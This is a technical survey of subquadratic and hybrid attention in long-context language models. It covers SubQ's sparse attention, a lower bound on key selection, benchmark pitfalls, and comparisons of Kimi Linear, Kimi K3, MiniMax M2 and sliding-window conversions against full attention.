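Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) outlines how the company built the model. The company took an existing open-weight model and replaced its full attention with Subquadratic Sparse Attention, the company's own method. It then trained the model on progressively longer texts, up to 2 million tokens, and then on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code.

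The company reports that the model found a single hidden fact in every test at 1 and 2 million tokens, and in 98 percent of tests at 6 and 12 million. It scored 99.12 percent on RULER, but at only 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, an attention layer needed 64.5 times less computation than full attention and ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, which is older than FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4.

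In December, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a model that reads up to 4 million tokens and scores 92.6 percent on RULER at that length. The table compares some of the model's other scores with the best scores among the rivals the company lists.

| Test | Savant | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning over several documents | 84.5 | 84.2 |
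| DeepSWE, software engineering | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Fin-RATE, financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 92.4 | 96.8 |

The speed figures are consistent with nearly linear growth. Savant produced its first token after 10.28 seconds at a million tokens and 45.00 seconds at 4 million, 4.4 times as long for four times the text. But these times include the rest of the model, whose computation grows linearly anyway, so they don't show how the selection step scales. Subquadratic calculates that Savant's attention needs 575 times less computation than full attention at 4 million tokens.

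The two announcements say that the model selects positions by their content but don't describe the algorithm. The June announcement refers readers to a technical report for the mechanism. Subquadratic says that the data company Appen independently verified the June benchmark results.

Even verified scores don't show how much accuracy SubQ loses by using the new attention, because the June announcement compares it with other companies' models, which differ in size and training. A direct test would compare SubQ with the original open-weight model after giving that model the same extra training with full attention. The company calls long-text training the strongest way it found to improve retrieval, so some of SubQ's accuracy may come from that training.

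### A lower bound on finding the important keys

The lower bounds described so far limit how fast an algorithm can compute attention's output. Haverbeck and colleagues also proved a bound on finding the keys that matter, which is the indexer's job.

In this version of the problem, an algorithm receives n keys and can take any fixed power of n steps, such as n³, to organise them. It then receives a query for which at least one key is guaranteed to get a share α of the attention, for example half. It must return a set of keys that together get at least that share. The theorem rules out any algorithm that does this on every input in n^(1−δ) steps per query, for any fixed δ above zero. It applies when the head dimension is of order log n and the entries are of order √(log n). Writing down the chosen keys counts toward the step limit, so the algorithm can't simply return most of them.

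The proof turns approximate nearest-neighbour search into a search for an important key. A direct translation would fail if many keys were about equally close to the query, because none would get a large share of the attention. Haverbeck and colleagues therefore make several copies of the keys and raise each key's score by a random amount. With high probability, in at least one copy a single close key gets far more weight than all the others, so any set of keys that holds a share α of the attention must include it.

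Haverbeck and colleagues state this theorem under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. But it also holds under the randomised Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, because a fast search after preprocessing would solve the closest pair problem too quickly. Suppose an algorithm could prepare m vectors in m³ steps and then answer each query in m^0.9 steps. We could then find an approximately closest pair between two lists of n vectors by splitting one list into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) vectors. Preparing each group would take n steps, so preparing all of them would take n^(5/3). Searching every group for each of the n vectors in the other list would take n × n^(2/3) × n^0.3 steps, about n^1.97. Both totals are truly subquadratic, which Rubinstein's theorem rules out if the hypothesis is true. The same argument works for any other fixed power of preprocessing.

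The bound doesn't rule out a useful saving at any particular size. In *Online Orthogonal Vectors Revisited*, Gajulapalli, Golovnev and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an algorithm prepares n vectors of zeros and ones and then checks whether a new vector is orthogonal to any of them. For vectors with c log n coordinates, their method takes about n^(1−1/O(c log c)) steps per query, which is truly sublinear for every fixed c. The search becomes hard only as c grows. With 128 coordinates and a million vectors, c is about 6.4. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms base 2, the method would save only a factor of about 2.2.

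### How the search can still work

Methods that score every key, such as DeepSeek's, don't conflict with the theorem because they take linear time per query. Tree search takes less than linear time, and so does SubQ's selection if it works as the company says. If the hypothesis is true, these faster methods must miss important keys on some inputs once the head dimension and entries are large enough. None of them is guaranteed to find the right keys on every input.

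They can still work well on ordinary text because trained models don't produce arbitrary keys. The keys must be arranged so that a summary of a group shows whether the group contains an important one. It isn't enough for each query to need only a few keys, because the theorem holds even when one key is guaranteed a large share of the attention. Distillation adapts the summaries to a particular model's queries and keys. Training from scratch can go further, because the model can learn to produce keys that its search will find.

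Models differ in how much of this structure they have. Tree search lost little accuracy on the Qwen models but much more on Nemotron and GLM-5.3-Flash. The last two have no explicit positional encodings, which may be part of the reason, though they also differ from the Qwen models in other ways.

### Tests that would expose a missed key

Finding one unusual sentence in repetitive text is a weak test, because the sentence stands out even in a summary. *FreeSolo* (2026) describes a harder test, a long list of unique key-value pairs followed by a question about one chosen at random. Every pair is equally likely to be asked about, so the model can't prioritise a few of them in advance. If the keys also look alike, as in some RULER tasks, a tree search may discard the branch that holds the answer. Moving the answer to different positions within a block would show whether the result depends on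 the surrounding text.

A failure is evidence against the search only if full attention succeeds on the same test. On RULER's two hardest tasks with similar keys, every method that Kubicek and colleagues tested, including the original attention, scored 5 or less at 10 million tokens. A useful comparison would keep the model and the number of selected keys the same but choose the keys by their exact scores. If the model then answered correctly, the faster search must have missed keys needed for the answer.

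Average measures can hide such failures. Keeping 97 percent of the attention on average may mean that every query loses 3 percent, or that 3 percent of queries lose everything. Overall prediction error has the same weakness. In the small models trained from scratch, PISA's loss on unseen text was 1.100, compared with 1.085 for full attention, but PISA scored less than half as high as full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

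Small samples are also a problem. Beyond a million tokens, Kubicek and colleagues used 20 prompts for each RULER task. A search that missed the key in 5 percent of prompts on average would have a 36 percent chance of a perfect score. With 100 prompts, that chance would be 0.6 percent.

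## How trained linear, sliding-window and hybrid models compare with full attention

The LessWrong post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* argues that every well-known alternative to full attention either is still quadratic as developers use it, with a smaller constant, or does worse on benchmarks. The post treats data from November 2025 as the latest available, so it predates some of the evidence below.

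### Five designs

| Design | The post's objection |
|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | A quarter of the layers still use full attention |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | The indexer scores every earlier token |
| Mamba | Linear, but no frontier model uses it in every layer |
| RWKV, another recurrent design | Linear, but no frontier model uses it in every layer |
| Text diffusion | Each pass over the output is quadratic |

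The post estimates that DeepSeek's indexer needs about an eighth as much compute as the attention it replaces, because narrower heads, 8-bit numbers and not computing values each halve the amount.

A text diffusion model starts with blank tokens and fills in many at once, over a fixed number of passes. It needs no KV cache, but every pass processes the whole output, so generating the output takes a multiple of the arithmetic an ordinary model needs.

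The post's case against Mamba and RWKV is weaker, because it rests mainly on the fact that no frontier model uses them without attention. Developers might avoid a design for other reasons, such as immature software. The post also mentions a few models with about 7 billion parameters, such as Codestral Mamba, that use only Mamba layers and reportedly match or slightly outperform full attention.

The commenter who suggested vector search (see the second section) proposed training the model by having it sometimes read keys that the search ranks low, as well as those it finds, so that it could learn when they had become useful. The post's author replied that this would not shrink the KV cache, whose size limits how many texts a processor can serve at once. The author also doubted that savings in training matter much, since most pretraining uses fairly short texts.

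The tree searches in the previous section, ZHA and the tree version of LSA, come close to what the commenter described. They lost a good deal of accuracy on some models, as the post's argument implies, but little on the Qwen models.

### One full-attention layer keeps a hybrid quadratic

If a hybrid model uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and a subquadratic method in the rest, it computes a quarter as many scores as a full-attention model, but that number still quadruples when the text doubles in length.

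Suppose the model in the first section, with a width of 8,192 and a causal mask, replaced full attention in three quarters of its layers with something that required no computation. By the operation counts given there, this would reduce prefill computation by a factor of about 3.0 at a million tokens and 3.9 at 10 million. The factor could never exceed 4, because a quarter of the layers would still use full attention.

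The KV cache shrinks by a constant factor too. Kimi K3, a hybrid, uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, each token adds 27 kilobytes to the model's cache, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used full attention. At a million tokens, that is 27 gigabytes instead of 105.

Keeping fewer full-attention layers saves more computation but risks worse retrieval. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that performance may also depend on which layers a developer converts, since some matter more than others.

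### Kimi Linear

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Moonshot AI, compares a hybrid with full attention. The company trained three models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, with the same training settings. Each model has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token.

The first model uses multi-head latent attention in every layer, a type of full attention that compresses the stored keys and values but still scores every permitted pair of tokens. The second is a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and the third, Kimi Linear, has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every full-attention layer. The first two rows of the table show short-text tests run after pretraining, and the other rows show tests on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

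| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR, telling similar passages apart | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA, finding code | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| Frames, combining facts from several documents | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2, long-text reasoning | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
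| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

These results show that a model need not lose accuracy when most of its layers have a fixed-size memory. But full attention scored higher than Kimi Linear on three of the eight long-text tests and, after fine-tuning, on two of the short ones, so the abstract's claim that Kimi Linear beat full attention on every task is too strong.

Part of Kimi Linear's lead over full attention may come from its position encoding rather than from linear attention. Its full-attention layers have no explicit position encoding. When Zhang and colleagues gave them rotary encoding, the long-text average fell by 2.7 points to 51.8, slightly below the full-attention model, which Kimi Linear had originally beaten by 2.3 points.

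The researchers also varied the ratio of layers in a smaller model with 16 layers, which they trained on texts of 4,096 tokens.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Even with a single full-attention layer, perplexity was less than 1 percent higher than with full attention in every layer. The comparison did not include a model with no full-attention layers. The LessWrong post says the Kimi team tried such a model and lost too much performance, but the passages it quotes only describe weak retrieval and copying in these models and report no measurements.

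To see whether the advantage holds as models grow, Zhang and colleagues trained both designs at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. They tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, which should favour full attention if it favours either. At these sizes, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation to reach the same loss. With C as the training compute in petaflop/s-days (the work a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second completes in a day), the fitted curves are

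full attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: loss = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

The curve for full attention starts higher but falls slightly faster, so the two curves would meet at about 30,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly 100 times the compute of one of the 48-billion-parameter models. Rounding in the published exponents alone could move that point by a factor of about three in either direction, so the curves don't show which design is better for the largest models.

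At a million tokens, Kimi Linear was 2.9 times as fast as full attention in prefill. In decoding, it was 2.2 times as fast when processing one text at a time, and 6.3 times as fast when the memory it saved was used to process more texts at once. The LessWrong post gave the same explanation for the 6.3 figure.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released the hybrid model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention, close to Kimi Linear's three-to-one ratio.

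The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with a million-token context window that ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models tested. It also reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than its predecessor, K2. That gain reflects combined changes to the attention, the connections between layers, the feed-forward networks and the training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. K3 is still strong evidence that a model with linear attention in three quarters of its layers can perform near the frontier.

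### Smaller matched comparisons

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compared full attention with several linear designs, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, in models with about 350 million parameters. Each model trained on up to 15 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The default hybrids had two linear layers for every full-attention layer. Hybrids often had lower loss, but models with only linear layers gained more training speed.

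The choice of linear layer can matter even when full-attention layers are present. In *M²RNN* (2026), a hybrid with 410 million parameters averaged 15.4 with Gated DeltaNet layers and 10.3 with Mamba-2 layers on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. Adding a layer of the paper's own recurrent design, which updates its state nonlinearly, raised the averages of such hybrids by up to 8 points.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

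Another Chinese company, MiniMax, built a hybrid model, MiniMax-Text-01, that combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. The company's report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), describes strong results on RULER, with a clear lead over other models at a million tokens. But MiniMax's next model family, M2, used full attention in every layer.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025), Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote that the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, MATH and LongBench. At a larger scale, however, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine several facts in sequence. The team built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but they didn't know whether the test would still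 predict real performance in bigger models.

Sun gives no scores for that comparison, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports scores for a second attempt, which used sliding windows. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. MiniMax converted part of M2's attention to sliding windows in several ways, and trained the converted models on hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens.

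| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several needles, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
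| MTOB, translating from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

MTOB tests how well a model can use a grammar book and other material in the prompt to translate to and from a language it hardly saw in training. The two directions use different scoring methods, so their scores can't be compared.

After fine-tuning, results were mixed on tasks that involve acting over many steps. Full attention beat the hybrid 54.7 to 50.2 on a software engineering test and 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecom help desk, but lost 62.3 to 67.5 on a simulated retail help desk. Full attention also led 53.4 to 51.5 on GAIA, a difference of two questions out of 103. MiniMax concluded that the differences were small up to 32,000 tokens, but that full attention was significantly better on longer tasks.

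This experiment tested converted models, and a hybrid trained from the start might do better. Sun writes that the heads that retrieve information from distant text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterward. Replacing such a head with a sliding window removes its access to distant tokens. Kimi Linear was trained from the start with few full-attention layers, and its linear layers, unlike a sliding window, can carry some information from the whole text.

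Software also influenced the decision. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. In practice, Sun lists three problems that developers still had to solve:

- The state of a linear layer is more sensitive to low-precision numbers than a KV cache is.
- A service needs to store its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it later, which is harder with a state that keeps changing.
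- Speculative decoding, in which a cheap model drafts several tokens for the main model to check, needs a version that works with linear attention.

Sun's post says that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected the benefits of linear and sparse attention to emerge as texts got longer. Many readers nevertheless took the post as a rejection of efficient attention in general. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a reply by a researcher who works on hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not said this.

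MiniMax's next model, M3, used sparse attention, which VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* presents as a response to the multi-hop failures the company saw while developing M2. The reference list of *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) dates M3 to June 2026 and lists a million-token context window. Sparse attention fits Sun's diagnosis better than a sliding window does, because a head can still select a token from anywhere in the text.

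### Sliding windows against retrofitted linear attention

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to retrofit linear attention to existing models. In August 2026, Microsoft researchers compared these conversions with a much simpler change in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026). The simpler change leaves the model's weights untouched and lets each token attend only to the first four tokens and the most recent ones. The first tokens are known as attention sinks because trained models attend heavily to them whatever they contain. Without them, a sliding window fails badly once the text is longer than the window.

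The comparison covered models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its linear version, QRWKV7, which needed 350 to 700 million tokens of retraining.

| Test | Full attention | Window of 64 | Window of 512 | QRWKV7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six short tests | 73.7 | 73.0 | Not tested | 72.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
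| HumanEval, programming | 64.0 | 12.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| LongBench | 36.5 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| RULER tasks | 98.6 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 61.0 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 45.2 |

Among the fixed-memory methods, the 512-token sliding window had the best average for every model tested, both on long texts and on the two tests where the model writes out its answer. The linear version scored higher on some individual tests, as the HumanEval and BABILong rows show. Both scored far below full attention on RULER.

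The window's advantage in finding hidden facts is also less impressive than it sounds, because much of its success may have come from facts that happened to be near the end of the text. With a window of 512 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found a single fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens in 19 to 23 percent of cases, compared with 6 to 17 percent for LoLCATs, a retrofit that combines linear attention with a window of the same size. A randomly placed fact would lie within the last 512 tokens about 13 percent of the time.

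The result applies to conversions with a limited training budget, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues say linear attention needs training from scratch or extensive retrofitting to show its benefits. They also left out hybrids with full-attention layers. So the finding doesn't conflict with Kimi Linear, but it suggests that a developer who wants a small, fixed memory and has little money for training should try a sliding window first.

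### Why benchmarks disagree

Some benchmarks depend little on full attention. On Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues' short tests, models with a 64-token window kept 99 percent of the original models' scores on average, although with the same window they got almost nothing right on GSM8K. A new design that matches full attention on the short tests may still be unable to use distant text.

Tests on short texts can even rank two designs in the opposite order from tests on long texts. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) trained hybrids of linear attention and sliding windows, without full attention. The model with the longest window, 2,048 tokens, did best on short reasoning tests, and the one with the shortest, 128, did worst. On RULER's retrieval tests with long texts, the 128-token model did much better than the 2,048-token one. The paper suggests that with a long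 window, training does too little to teach the linear layers to carry information over long distances.

*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) found a similar reversal in models with a billion parameters. A Transformer with both sliding-window and full-attention layers beat one with only full attention on short tasks but fell behind on RULER.

Models without full attention often fail to find a single hidden fact, so this is a useful test for them. It is of little use for comparing hybrids, because one full-attention layer may be enough to retrieve the fact. Even with several facts hidden in 32,000 tokens, M2's sliding-window version scored 99 percent.

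Multi-hop questions are harder for a hybrid. When one lookup depends on the result of another, as in the k-hop task described earlier, it has to happen in a later layer unless the model writes the first result down. A model with few full-attention layers has fewer chances to make such lookups in sequence, which may explain the deficits Sun describes, although he doesn't give a cause.

Aggregation tasks require information from many parts of a text. To find the most common words, a model has to count them across the whole text. In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend to only a small part of it, so the full-attention layers must collect most of the information. Aggregation was one of the tasks on which M2's hybrid lost the most, and the loss appeared only at 128,000 tokens.

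RULER includes both kinds of task, but a high score isn't sufficient evidence either. MiniMax-Text-01 did very well on RULER before its developers found the problems with multi-hop reasoning. Several of RULER's artificial tasks need only one lookup, and a chain of simple statements in artificial text may be easier to follow than an argument in a real document. Kimi Linear had its largest deficits on Frames and LongBench v2, which require reasoning over real documents, but these deficits were under two points and may be due to chance.

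A test that full attention fails can't distinguish between designs. On BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and places in passages from books, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.1 percent at 8,000 tokens both with full attention and with a window of 64.

### What current models use

Open-weight developers have settled on several different combinations. The table lists some of those that Raschka and the MiniMax report describe.

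| Model | Cheaper layers | Layers that can reach any token |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | None | Full attention, all 62 layers |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 layers | Full attention, 24 layers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 layers | Sparse attention with an indexer, 24 layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | Latent attention with an indexer |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, from Meta | Sliding window | Full attention |

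Zhang and colleagues also cite Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron models as hybrids that combine linear layers with some full attention. Sun cites OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's CWM as sliding-window hybrids that work well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, no longer has any full-attention layers. Each query in its 24 sparse layers reads at most 2,048 tokens. But if the indexer scores every earlier token, as in DeepSeek's original design, the model's compute still grows quadratically with context length. In that case, the LessWrong post's description still fits the best-known open models a year later, although the constant factors are much smaller.

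The attention methods of the strongest closed models are not public. *Google seemingly solved efficient attention* is a self-described speculative post about what Gemini 3 Pro uses. The size of a model's context window doesn't show which method it uses, because a company with enough memory and processors can serve long texts with full attention. By SGLang's figures, a version of Kimi K3 with full attention in every layer would need 105 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, which a single server with several processors could hold.
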